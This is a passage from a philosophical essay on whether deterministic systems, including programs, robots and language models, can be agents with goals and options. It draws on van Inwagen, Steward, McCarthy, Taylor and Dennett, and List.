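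Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or to stop another mouse from having it. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by offering the mouse bread, but there will always be others that the experiments done so far don't distinguish. This is also true of people, yet when we can't tell whether a man wants to win a tennis match or to win it quickly, we don't usually conclude that he has no goal.

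They also point out that MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that has no goals. If two mice want the same cheese, each may have to work out what the other will do, including what the other expects it to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bad at judging smells, or it may be bluffing. The calculations soon become unmanageable. This limits what researchers can measure, though a quantity that is hard to calculate may still have a definite value.

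Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals doesn't reveal its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. But the weights determine everything such a network does, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups must come from a difference in the weights that the program failed to find. Sorting points into two categories is also a poor example of having a goal. Researchers who studied the activity inside larger networks have had more success, and found evidence of planning in some.

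Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, draw the opposite lesson from the trouble with behavioural measures. They think we should start from mechanisms, since a system can imitate an agent's behaviour without being one, and a real agent can be prevented from showing what it can do. The best poker player at the table may lose because of the cards. They sort systems into three classes:

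- Class I systems only react. Their output is the input, scaled or shifted, with some noise.
- Class II systems transform the input by a fixed rule, and their response can depend on what happened earlier.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

A Class III system produces an output R<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub>[I<sub>t</sub>] plus noise, where I<sub>t</sub> is the input and T<sub>t</sub> is the current rule. The next rule depends on the current rule and output, T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>). Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. To illustrate the classes, they simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it received earlier) and a memristor with extra feedback that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When they drove each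 with a regular signal, the thermostat responded at once and the plain memristor traced the same loop repeatedly. The adjustable memristor's loop gradually shifted, and its delay grew.

The thermostat is a poor test of Kagan and colleagues' view, because the one they simulated switches on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input, more like a timer. They also mention modern thermostats that use a running total of past errors. That total is a kind of memory, which would seem to put these thermostats in Class II.

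They reject the claim that agency depends on a frame, because that would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But their own classes seem to depend on one. If we count T<sub>t</sub> as part of the system's state, like MENACE's beads, a Class III system becomes a Class II system with a more complicated memory. They describe the plain memristor this way, treating its changing resistance as a state and the equations behind it as a fixed rule. The adjustable memristor has fixed equations too, so it can be described the same way. Both descriptions predict the same shifting loop and the same growing delay. An engineer can measure these under either description, and can also check whether the changes help the device achieve anything.

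## Whether determinism would remove human agency

Someone could accept every measurement described so far and still deny that any machine is an agent, because a machine's program and inputs determine everything it does. A real mouse that finds the ice slippery and turns the other way seems to choose, but on this view a robot mouse that did the same would only be doing what it was always going to do.

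The usual reply is the parity argument, which in this case runs as follows.

1. If being determined stops a program from being an agent, it would also stop people from being agents if determinism were true.
2. People would still be agents if determinism were true.
3. So being determined doesn't by itself stop a program from being an agent.

The argument assumes only that determinism could be true, and physicists have not ruled it out. In *Free Will*, Derk Pereboom describes three interpretations of quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's, hidden facts about particles fix everything that happens. In Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's, each particle has a small chance at any moment of jumping to a more definite position, and nothing fixes in advance whether it will. In Hugh Everett's, every outcome occurs in some world, so the whole is deterministic although it looks random from inside any one world.

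Programs may be determined while people are not, but this would justify treating them differently only if indeterminism made something an agent. Suppose an engineer connected Sumpy, the program that tidied a computer's files, to a source of truly random numbers and used them to set which file it compressed first. Sumpy would no longer be determined, but hardly anyone who had denied that it was an agent would change their mind. People might also be close to determined. Pereboom points out that quantum randomness may almost vanish at the level of neurons, as it does in bridges. If everything we did were 99.9 per cent probable given what came before, we would technically be undetermined, but it would make no practical difference.

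The critic could instead say that people understand their reasons, while a program merely follows instructions. That may well be a relevant difference, but it would count against the program whether or not the program was determined. So the first premise seems true. The second is harder to assess. Few people believe that a discovery in physics could show that nobody has ever made a cup of tea, but there is a famous argument that determinism would take something important away from us.

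### The consequence argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave this argument its best-known form in 1983. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born isn't up to us, and neither are the laws, so our acts aren't up to us either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) goes through a formal version. Suppose that Maria orders soup in a restaurant, and let P be the statement that she does. H describes the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, and L states all the laws of nature. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and N means "it is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about it, that". Van Inwagen uses two rules:

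- Alpha: if something is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about it.
- Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

For example, if nobody can stop the sun from exploding, and nobody can stop the explosion from ending all life on earth, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends. The argument then has seven steps:

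1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies about Maria's order.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This restates step 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)), by Alpha.
4. N H. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P), by Beta from steps 3 and 4.
6. N L. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N P, by Beta from steps 5 and 6. Nobody, including Maria, has a choice about whether she orders soup.

Beta was faulty in its original form. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, although somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Beta then implies that nobody has a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, but somebody could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the objection and repaired the argument by redefining N to mean that nobody can do anything that might make the statement false.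 Tossing the coin might make it land heads, so the example is no longer a counterexample to Beta.

David Lewis replied more generally that if Maria had ordered salad in a determined world, the past or the laws would have been different, but it doesn't follow that she would have made them different. Similarly, if a friend whose train was late had arrived on time, her train would have been punctual, but her arrival wouldn't have made it punctual. A compatibilist who follows Lewis can say that Maria was able to order salad, although she would have done so only if the past or the laws had been slightly different. This is still disputed, and many people find it hard to believe because they think that what we can do has to fit the past and the laws as they are.

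For the parity argument, the implications of van Inwagen's conclusion matter more than whether it is true. He concludes that Maria couldn't have done anything else. Even if he is right, she still read the menu, wanted something hot, believed that the soup was hot, and ordered it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incompatibilist can accept that people in a determined world make choices, at least in the sense that dogs and young children do, and that their choices have effects. Maria is still an agent if an agent is something that pursues goals in light of how it represents its situation.

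Philosophers on both sides mostly agree that determinism would not make choices useless, though people often imagine that it would. In 1770 Baron d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not. Maria's case is different because she gets soup as a result of choosing it, whereas the swimmer ends up in the same place whatever he decides.

### Sceptics who keep the agent

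Pereboom doesn't believe in free will, at least in the sense he thinks philosophers are really arguing about. He says the term can mean being able to refrain from what one does, acting in a way that causes beyond one's control don't determine, or being able to act rationally in response to reasons. He sets the last sense aside because almost everyone agrees that people have that ability.

Pereboom thinks the sense of free will that divides philosophers is the control someone would need to deserve blame or praise simply for what she did. He calls this kind of deserving "basic desert" and illustrates it with an example adapted from Kant. A man on an isolated island viciously murders everyone else there, and his hatred is so ingrained that he will never reform. Punishing him would not deter or protect anyone. Anyone who still feels that he deserves to suffer is thinking of basic desert.

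Pereboom and Caruso claim in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism* that nobody has the control that basic desert requires, whether or not determinism is true. They explicitly accept that what we will affects what we do. They also think it reasonable to ask a wrongdoer why he decided to act as he did, to demand an apology, and to ask him to change. These practices would make little sense if he hadn't decided anything.

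The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, in his 2023 book *Determined*, argues that no one deserves blame or praise, because our genes, hormones, upbringing and culture make us do what we do. He doesn't deny that people form intentions and act on them. He criticizes courts for asking whether a defendant intended a crime without also asking where the intention came from.

Some scientists have argued that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything, which would threaten agency more directly. In Benjamin Libet's experiments of the 1980s, people flexed a hand when they felt like it and reported when they had become aware of intending to. The reported time was about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but electrical activity in the brain had begun to build up 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported time. John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues later used brain scans to predict which of two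 buttons someone would press, up to ten seconds before the person was aware of choosing. Their predictions were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Pereboom and Caruso think these results show much less, although they might have welcomed them as support. The early brain activity may be an urge or a preparation that comes before the decision. Libet's volunteers had also consciously agreed beforehand to flex at some point, and that general intention probably helped to cause each movement, just as someone who has decided to cook dinner doesn't need a separate conscious decision for every stir. Determinism is a separate issue, since the brain activity could come first even in an undetermined world, and conscious intentions could still cause actions in a determined one.

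In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) presents a case designed to show that people can accept determinism and deliberate without contradicting themselves or suffering psychological strain. His case addresses the concern that determinists might be unable to weigh up two options, believing that only one of them could happen. If Levy is right, someone who became a determinist while choosing a meal would still have to decide what to eat.

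### Settling what was still open

Van Lier borrowed from Helen Steward the idea that an agent settles things, such as when to eat and which way to go. Steward (2012) draws a much stronger conclusion from this idea in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, where she argues that a determined world would contain no agents, human or animal. She calls this view agency incompatibilism, and it contradicts the claim that people would still be agents.

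Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs Helen Steward's main argument before criticizing it. According to the argument, when an agent acts, something must be up to it, which requires the agent to settle something at the time. An agent can settle only what is still open. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before there were any animals had already settled everything, so no animal would ever settle anything, and therefore none would act.

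On Steward's view, a bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can vary its route, its speed and how often it stops to look. She thinks that if the cat is really acting, it has the power not to make the exact movements it makes at the moment it makes them. Such alternatives usually have no moral importance. A rescuer who runs through the door of a burning house deserves no less credit because he could have used the window. For Steward, the alternatives matter because without them there would be no agent to credit.

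Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment seems to count against Steward's view. Jones votes yes for his own reasons. Unknown to him, Black is monitoring his brain and would take it over if Jones were about to vote no, but never has to. So Jones seems to have acted even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Steward replies that if Black had taken over, the resulting movement wouldn't have been Jones's action, so Jones was able not to act as he did. Steward (2021) defends this reply again in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, arguing that leeway is part of being the source of an action.

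Steward also attacks the standard philosophical account of action, on which someone acts when her beliefs and desires cause her body to move. Philosophers who hold this view have to add that the beliefs and desires must cause the movement in the right way, because of cases like one Donald Davidson described. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man on purpose, or perhaps do anything at all. Steward suspects that "in the right way" just means that the agent was the source of the movement, which is what the account was supposed to explain. She adds that we do many things, such as jiggling a foot, without any obvious belief or desire behind them.

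These are good objections, but one can accept them without accepting her view of determinism. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) agrees with her that the standard account fails and that not all causation runs from parts to wholes, but holds that compatibilists can accept both claims. Clarke similarly argues that determinism leaves open what sort of thing can be a cause, so an animal might cause its own movements in a determined world.

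Clarke's main objection to Steward is that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose he reads about Kennedy's assassination and finally makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He has then settled what he believes, and this could be true even if the state of the world billions of years ago guaranteed that he would reach that conclusion. His conclusion would already have been settled in one sense, but he would still have settled it in another by making up his mind. Steward needs to show that agency requires settling things in the sense that excludes determinism.

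Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, accepts that someone can settle, in one sense, what was already settled in another. She says that which sense belongs to our concept of agency is an empirical question, and she looks to developmental psychology for the answer. Babies a few months old seem to treat some things around them very differently from others. According to Steward, people grow up thinking of these things as moving themselves, perceiving and wanting things, and doing what nothing beforehand made inevitable. She admits that the evidence for the last part of this claim isn't conclusive.

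Even if Steward is right about how people think, people might be wrong about agents. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but when physicists found that atoms have parts, they didn't conclude that there are no atoms. If determinism turned out to be true, we could conclude that agents are real but don't settle things in Steward's sense. She answers that our way of thinking about animals has probably lasted because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation for why it is useful is that it is broadly correct. But it could be useful for predicting animals, and correct that they have goals, without being correct about the physics.

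Steward recognizes that people find it absurd that physicists might discover there were never any agents. She quotes John Martin Fischer, who thinks our nature as responsible agents shouldn't depend on whether certain regularities in physics hold with a probability of 100 per cent or 98. Part of her answer is that determinism is a claim about every fact, including facts about speeches and stock market crashes, and physicists have no special authority over those. But she allows that they might one day prove determinism. If they did, she says she would have to withdraw her claim that agency is essentially undetermined, so she would still hold that agents exist.

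Until then, she has to accept that no spider has ever acted unless there is real indeterminism in its nervous system, in the right places and at the right times. Compatibilists have to accept that a cat that went left round a bush settled which way it went, even though the whole past and the laws of nature allowed it no other way to go. I find the second easier to believe, mainly because we can see, without checking the cat's neurons for randomness, that it went left to get to the mouse.

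### If neurons do all the causing

Steward also has a reason for distinguishing animals from computers that doesn't depend on determinism. When a computer opens a program, changes in some of its parts cause changes in others, and she thinks the computer as a whole adds nothing to the explanation. But the same seems true of a person. If neurons make other neurons fire, and these make muscles contract, there may be nothing left for the person to do. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

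Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, distinguish three ways in which an explanation can seem to leave no role for the agent. It may redescribe the whole organism on a smaller scale, perhaps all the way down to quantum fields. It may attribute what the organism does to one part or state inside it, such as a belief or a group of neurons. Or it may trace everything the organism does to events in its surroundings. None of these explanations has to assume that the world is deterministic.

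Pereboom and Caruso use the same name for a difficulty that arises when events don't determine a decision. Suppose a woman has reasons to lie and reasons to tell the truth, and everything up to the moment of decision leaves both possible. If only events cause decisions, it seems that nothing about her settles whether she lies. So a little randomness in the brain wouldn't restore an agent who had disappeared.

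The simplest answer follows from List's argument about levels. An agent's neurons don't compete with her, because their activity is how she acts. Levy (2018), in *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*, defends a version of this against the philosopher John Doris, who thinks that processes we wouldn't endorse defeat our agency when they cause our behaviour. Levy replies that these mechanisms enable us to notice and respond to reasons. When a driver brakes for a child who runs into the road, the circuits that detect the child and move the driver's foot are how she avoids him.

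Steward agrees that an animal's actions consist of activity in its parts, but she also thinks that the whole animal influences those parts. To type a paragraph, she needs at the same time her knowledge of English, eight fingers in the right places, her balance, and her eyes on the screen. Earlier events among her neurons might explain each of these separately without explaining why they happen together. She compares Aristotle's story of a man who goes to a well and meets ruffians who kill him. His being there had a cause, and so did theirs, but their meeting was a coincidence. The events in a typist's brain clearly don't occur together by coincidence, so Steward thinks that something at a higher level must coordinate them, and that the highest level is the whole animal.

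This argument shows that a list of separate causes can leave something out. But the missing explanation may not be an influence of the whole on its parts. Evolution, growth and years of practice might explain why the typist's brain and fingers work together so well, and all of these could operate through ordinary causes among smaller things. The parts of a computer also work together, because an operating system controls which program uses the processor and when. If such coordination is enough to make an animal a cause in its own right, Steward needs a further reason to deny that the computer is one too.

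Potter and Mitchell try to say what a system would need for the whole of it to be a cause, without anything supernatural. They propose eight conditions, all of which they regard as matters of degree:

- a boundary, and a use of energy, that keep the system distinct from its surroundings
- persistence through time
- activity that begins inside it
- integration of its parts
- some indeterminacy at the lowest physical level
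- states that different physical arrangements could realize
- a past that shapes what it does
- norms that apply to the agent as a whole

A single cell illustrates the early conditions. When a chemical attaches to the outer end of a receptor in the cell's membrane, the receptor changes shape, which affects what happens inside the cell even though the chemical never enters. The cell's response also depends on the state it was already in. The cell keeps replacing its atoms, but its self-maintaining pattern of activity persists, so Potter and Mitchell think it would be hard to single out one part as the real cause. Brains also generate their own activity. The activity associated with a particular task is typically only 1 or 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas.

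This is a plausible answer to the objection that an organism's surroundings simply control what it does, and it gives biologists something to measure. But because Potter and Mitchell treat every condition as necessary, including indeterminacy at the lowest level, they would have to say that organisms in a deterministic world are not causes in the sense they care about. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that modern physics doesn't support the idea that the past determines our choices. If he is right, the indeterminacy requirement excludes no actual organism. The requirement also seems to add little to their account, since a cell in a deterministic world could still have a membrane, maintain itself, and respond differently because of its past.

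A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the other conditions to some degree. It has a casing, lasts for years, and steers by a map it learned, but it doesn't rebuild itself as a cell does, and if it breaks down, that is arguably bad only for its owner. Anyone who thinks agency requires these things has a reason to doubt that the vacuum cleaner is an agent, and that reason would still apply if quantum noise affected its circuits.

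### What parity leaves open

If determinism doesn't disqualify people as agents, it doesn't disqualify programs or pendulums either. The parity argument therefore removes one objection but gives no positive reason to think that any particular machine is an agent. Finding such a reason still requires looking for goals, representations of the machine's situation, and behaviour that would change if the machine's actions stopped working.

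People also differ from existing machines in ways that have nothing to do with determinism. They feel hunger, keep their own bodies going, and sometimes wonder whether what they want is worth having. How much these differences matter depends on what we mean by "agent". The ability to respond to moral reasons matters a great deal if we are asking whether someone is responsible for a theft, and much less if we are asking whether a crow is trying to open a nut. Potter notes that we also draw distinctions among people without needing to know whether the laws of nature are deterministic. For example, we think a man who steals bread because his family is starving has less control over the situation than one who steals it for fun.

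Prior causes may determine what a payroll clerk does just as fully as what a payroll program does. If someone enters the same employee twice, the program prints two payslips. The clerk notices the repeated name, calls the employee to check, and stops the second payment, because she is trying to pay people what they are owed.

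## How a deterministic system can have options

The payroll clerk could have let the second payment go through. A colleague reviewing her work would say so, and might give her some credit for stopping it. But if the past and the laws of nature allowed her to do only one thing, it is hard to see what "could" means. The difficulty is more obvious with a program, because someone can restart it from the same state and watch it do the same thing again.

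### A program that considers its moves

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), the computer scientist John McCarthy argues that a deterministic machine can make choices. One of his examples is a chess program that first lists moves it can make and works out the consequences of each, then plays the move whose consequences it prefers. Both stages are deterministic, but the first uses a theory of the game that leaves open which move will happen, implying only that castling would lead to one position and taking the bishop to another. McCarthy thinks this is the most basic part of human free will, and he suggests that readers who object on philosophical grounds to calling it real free will call it imitation free will.

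He states the idea in situation calculus, a logical notation for actions and their effects. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a happens in situation s. If someone can do either a<sub>1</sub> or a<sub>2</sub>, then

Choose(actor, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, s) = a<sub>1</sub> if the actor prefers Result(a<sub>1</sub>, s) to Result(a<sub>2</sub>, s), and a<sub>2</sub> otherwise

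Under a further formula, the actor does whatever Choose selects. McCarthy applies this to "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer and would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after the other. John will therefore choose the action that leads to $2 million. But the calculation also includes the other action, and John would have chosen it if it had led to more money.

John compares rough descriptions of what would happen, not complete states of the world. He can therefore compare two futures even if physics allows only one, but he could also be wrong about his options. A prisoner who doesn't know that his cell is locked may consider leaving and decide to stay, even though he could not have left. McCarthy's account seems to need a small added condition, that the system would carry out the action if it selected it. A chess program normally meets this condition, because if its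 second stage had selected castling, it would have castled.

McCarthy's test depends on what is inside the program. A program for noughts and crosses usually compares possible moves, but a programmer could replace it with a table listing the move it would make in each position. McCarthy says the table would not have free will in his sense, although nobody could tell the two apart by playing against them. Ken Thompson built real programs of this kind for chess, which looked up their moves in endgames with five or fewer pieces. Someone who examined a program's workings and found that it compared moves would have learned that it did have options, although people often expect an explanation to show that it had none.

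By this test, almost no animals have free will. McCarthy suspects that a frog flicking its tongue at a fly is just reacting, and he proposes an experiment to find out whether apes do more. An ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set in two ways, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could get the prize with the other 32 without trial and error, it would presumably be working out where the prize would go.

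The test also excludes much human action. As McCarthy points out, people often practise something so that they no longer have to compare alternatives. An experienced driver who brakes for a child doesn't first consider what would happen if she kept going, but she is still acting, and acting well. McCarthy has described one important way of having options, and a system could be an agent without using it often.

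### Whether the program could have castled

McCarthy considers what happens inside a program when it makes a choice. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, are more interested in what someone or something would do in a range of similar situations. They also use chess, and imagine two programs, A and B, playing each other repeatedly on one computer. The games differ because the programs sometimes use a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose digits look random. But restarting the computer would produce exactly the same series of games, as Taylor and Dennett say in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*

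Suppose A moves a pawn in one of these games and goes on to lose, and a commentator says that it could have castled. Replaying the game from exactly the same state can't show whether the commentator is right, because A will move the pawn again whether or not it was programmed to castle. A more useful test is to change something minor, such as the next pseudo-random digit, and see what A does. If A castles in some of these nearby cases, there is a good sense in which it could have castled. If its programmer forgot to include castling, it won't castle in any of them.

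Taylor and Dennett state this in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. Something is possible if it happens in at least one world in a set X, and how large X should be depends partly on the speaker's purpose. They discuss a remark by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it with conditions precisely as they were. X shouldn't include every possible world, because even a hopeless golfer holes the putt in a world where he has had years of lessons. But Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to include only worlds identical to ours up to the moment of the putt. Austin himself said that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed it, and any further putt would take place in slightly different conditions.

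The nearby cases also matter for explaining results. Suppose A wins 900 of 1,000 games. The computer's starting state determined the winner of every game. But someone who traced all 1,000 games one instruction at a time might still not know why A usually won, or whether it would win most of the next 1,000 from a different starting digit. A better explanation would be that A looks further ahead, or that B undervalues its bishops. These facts about the programs' competence also explain why A would have won most games from other starting points.

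Taylor and Dennett think that people who fear determinism often confuse two kinds of cause. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) explains the point with the assassination of President Kennedy. If determinism is true, the exact state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for his death but not necessary, because he could still have been assassinated if that state had been different. People who ask why he died, or who is to blame, are looking for something that made a difference, such as Oswald pulling the trigger. Likewise, the computer's exact starting state was sufficient for A's 900 wins, but A's skill made more of a difference.

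John Martin Fischer (2003), in a review of Dennett's *Freedom Evolves*, accepts that scientists often need this broad notion of possibility, partly because they don't know every detail of the past. But he thinks that when we decide what to do, we picture several paths branching off from the actual past. A benefit on one path is a reason to take it only if we can "get there from here", and A can't get to a world in which the last digit was different. One reader of Philosophical Disquisitions similarly complained that using the broad notion was like saying the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle.

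Fischer is right that Taylor and Dennett have not shown that anyone has the freedom he describes. They do not claim to, since Dennett doubts that we have reason to be interested in it. Their direct reply to the consequence argument is less successful. Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's alleged refutation of the Consequence Argument*, argues that the reply doesn't work against a more standard version of the argument. *Determinism and inevitability* raises what it calls a serious objection to Dennett's related argument that a deterministic universe might contain events that were not inevitable.

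But the freedom Fischer describes may not give Austin what he wanted. Philosophical Disquisitions raises a version of the disappearing-agent problem: if the same past could lead to either result, nothing about Austin's skill or effort would explain which one he got. An incompatibilist can answer that Austin himself made the difference. But to find out whether he is good at short putts, or whether a program knows how to castle, we should look at the nearby cases.

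### Two futures from one description

List thinks free will requires alternatives, so he has to explain how a determined person, or a deterministic program, can have them. Some compatibilists avoid this problem because they think free will doesn't require alternatives. (In a recent survey, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers were compatibilists.) Dennett sometimes took this view, using the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly refused to renounce his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett thought Luther acted freely although he couldn't have done otherwise. List thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

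He does this by applying his argument about levels to possibility. Suppose a system has four detailed states, and state 1 is always followed by state 3, and state 2 by state 4. In this description, only one thing can ever happen next. A coarser description might group states 1 and 2 together as A, and call state 3 B and state 4 C. If we hold fixed only that the system is in A, it may go to B or to C. The system is deterministic at the detailed level and indeterministic at the coarser one, and both descriptions are correct.

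Taylor and Dennett's chess program fits this pattern. States 1 and 2 could have the same board position but differ in whether the next pseudo-random digit is even or odd. Castling is B and moving the pawn is C. For a woman at a fork in a path, states 1 and 2 might be slightly different patterns of brain activity. Her beliefs and wishes are the same in both, but one leads her to go left and the other right.

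A critic will say that this only reflects missing information. The woman is in either state 1 or state 2, and if she is in state 1, she will go left. After someone shuffles a pack of cards, we say that the top card could be anything, even though it is already one particular card. "She could go either way" might express the same sort of ignorance.

List answers that possibility is always relative to a level of description. A psychologist describes the woman by her beliefs and wishes, and this is not a failed attempt to describe her neurons. Given that description, both paths are possible, and they remain possible even if a neuroscientist finds out that she is in state 1. So the alternatives don't depend on what anyone knows. But the same is true of the cards, because "someone has shuffled this pack" is compatible with any top card, even if someone has looked at it. List's answer shows that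 such alternatives are objective, but not that anyone can choose between them.

Forecasters describe the weather by measurements such as temperature, pressure and wind speed over large areas. The same measurements can be followed by rain one day and sunshine another because of smaller-scale differences in the air. The weather therefore has alternatives in the same way as the four-state system, but it doesn't choose whether to rain. List can accept this, since he says the point about levels applies to systems in general. To have options, a system must also be an intentional agent, and the best explanation of its behaviour must treat it as one.

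List argues that this kind of explanation assumes that the agent has options, evaluates them in light of its goals, and picks one on that basis. For example, a political scientist who explains why someone voted Green assumes that the voter could have picked another party, whereas nobody explains a storm by the options it considered. Explanations of choices are often about a contrast, such as why a self-driving car drove on at a junction rather than stopping.

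The four states therefore show only that a system can, without contradiction, have several possible futures at one level and only one at another. The reason to believe that the woman has options is that we explain what she does by treating her as someone who wants to get somewhere and is deciding on a path. Fischer could still object that she can't get to the right-hand path from here. List would have to reply that "here" means her situation as an agent, with her beliefs and wishes, and doesn't include the exact state of every neuron. That reply makes sense of how people talk about their choices, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that the exact state of her neurons is part of the past she can't change.

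### Whether the goal makes the difference

A system could have a goal and several options without its goal affecting which option it takes. List therefore also requires causal control, and he uses the same test for it that identified the committee member's intention as the cause of his vote. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel to room 12, and the room number is stored in its memory. If an engineer changes the number to 30, the robot goes to room 30. If she leaves the number alone and moves the program to a different make of chip, the robot still goes to room 12. The robot's action varies with its goal and stays the same when irrelevant details change.

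Another robot might display "I am taking this parcel to room 12" on a screen while a groove in the floor guides its wheels there. The two robots would usually look much the same. But if the engineer changed the message on its screen, the second robot would still go to room 12, so the goal it displays does not control what it does. Finding the groove would be a good reason to withdraw the claim that the second robot was acting on that goal, whereas finding the stored room number in the first robot would support the same claim about the first.

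List borrows the term "control variable" for something whose changes produce systematic changes in what we want to explain. The philosopher John Campbell argues that psychological states can be control variables for human actions, although nothing at the physical level is. For instance, someone who wants a colleague to vote differently will usually do better to give him new information than to try to alter his brain activity directly.

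A thermostat seems to have causal control too, because turning up its dial keeps the boiler on longer. So List needs his other conditions, particularly that the system is an intentional agent. The test also doesn't depend on where a goal came from. Somebody else gave the robot its room number, but a woman whose parents raised her to want to be a doctor still acts on her own wish when she applies to medical school. List thinks it is unrealistic to require control over everything that shaped one's character, because no human has it.

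Some critics think it matters that many machines do nothing until a person tells them to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should treat what such machines do as part of a collaboration in which people start and supervise the work. List replies that a system can make choices while carrying out a task even if, like a hibernating animal, it is inactive the rest of the time. A taxi driver also waits for someone to name a destination, and then has to choose a route.

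### What happens when we add randomness

Random numbers would not have turned Sumpy into an agent. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, helps to show why, because it can run with or without random choices. The model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and at each step a network calculates a probability for every possible next piece. Suppose someone asks for help getting to Leeds, and after "You should take the" the network gives "train" a probability of 0.7 and "bus" 0.3. The program writes "train" every time if it always picks the more probable word, and about seven times in ten if it samples, which means picking at random according to those probabilities.

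Everything in this example that could count as considering the traveller's needs happens before the program samples a word. The network takes in the same request and calculates the same probabilities with or without sampling, so sampling doesn't affect whether it represents what the traveller wants and is trying to provide it. On a longer task, sampling can greatly change what the program writes, because once it has written "bus", it will go on to write about bus stops instead of platforms, but that doesn't make it more of an agent.

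In practice, sampling normally uses pseudo-random numbers, so a program that samples can be just as deterministic as one that doesn't. An engineer looking for a fault can start the number generator from the same point and, if everything else is the same, get the same reply again. It would be strange if this stopped the program from being an agent.

She could instead use a source of quantum randomness, such as a Geiger counter. Information Philosopher points out that a chess program connected to one would not repeat its games after a restart. It also argues that quantum random numbers are better for secret codes, because a fast enough computer could work out the procedure behind pseudo-random ones. These differences are real, but a program that castles because a Geiger counter clicked has no better claim to have chosen the move than one that castles because of a pseudo-random digit. McCarthy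 similarly says that making the results of actions probabilistic, or even quantum, would not change the nature of the free will he describes.

The physicist Mark Hadley argues in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* that no conceivable test could tell an indeterministic agent from a complicated automaton. If he is right, people who recognize agents by their behavior must be responding to something other than indeterminism, such as how well the agents cope with obstacles.

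Randomness can still be useful to an agent. If a footballer always puts penalties in the same corner, goalkeepers will soon dive that way, so she may do better to vary her kicks at random. Information Philosopher suggests that living things evolved to suppress random noise when it doesn't help them and to exploit it when it does. But the footballer benefits from randomness because she is already trying to score.

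### The diner who never orders wine

If choice doesn't need randomness, it shouldn't need unpredictability either. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they understand his reason. Someone eating in a restaurant that serves only water is equally predictable, but only List has a choice. If a doctor told them both that a glass of wine would save their lives, List would presumably order one, while the other diner would have to go somewhere else.

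This example creates a problem for the four-state model. Suppose we describe List coarsely, as someone in a restaurant who prefers not to drink alcohol. If he always acts on that preference, every detailed state that fits the description leads to a soft drink. States 1 and 2 would then both lead to B, and C would never follow from A. By the model's standard, he has no alternative, although he insists he could have chosen differently.

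The best answer is probably that his options are settled before his preferences are considered. The wine is on the menu, he could pay for it, and the waiter would bring it if he asked. In List's pattern of explanation, too, the agent first has options and then evaluates them. Luther's choice can be understood the same way, as he had the option of renouncing his views and strongly rejected it. But if this is right, having options doesn't require that the agent's coarse state leave open what it will do. A deterministic program whose goals make its choice completely predictable could have options too.

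McCarthy's two stages describe the diner well. Wine is among the options he could consider, and he rejects it because of his preferences. McCarthy also notes that people often discard obviously bad options before comparing the rest. A person asked about a discarded option may say, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". The "could" refers to the full list of options, and the "can't" refers to the list that remains after she has removed those she would never accept.

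### Martela's claim about language models

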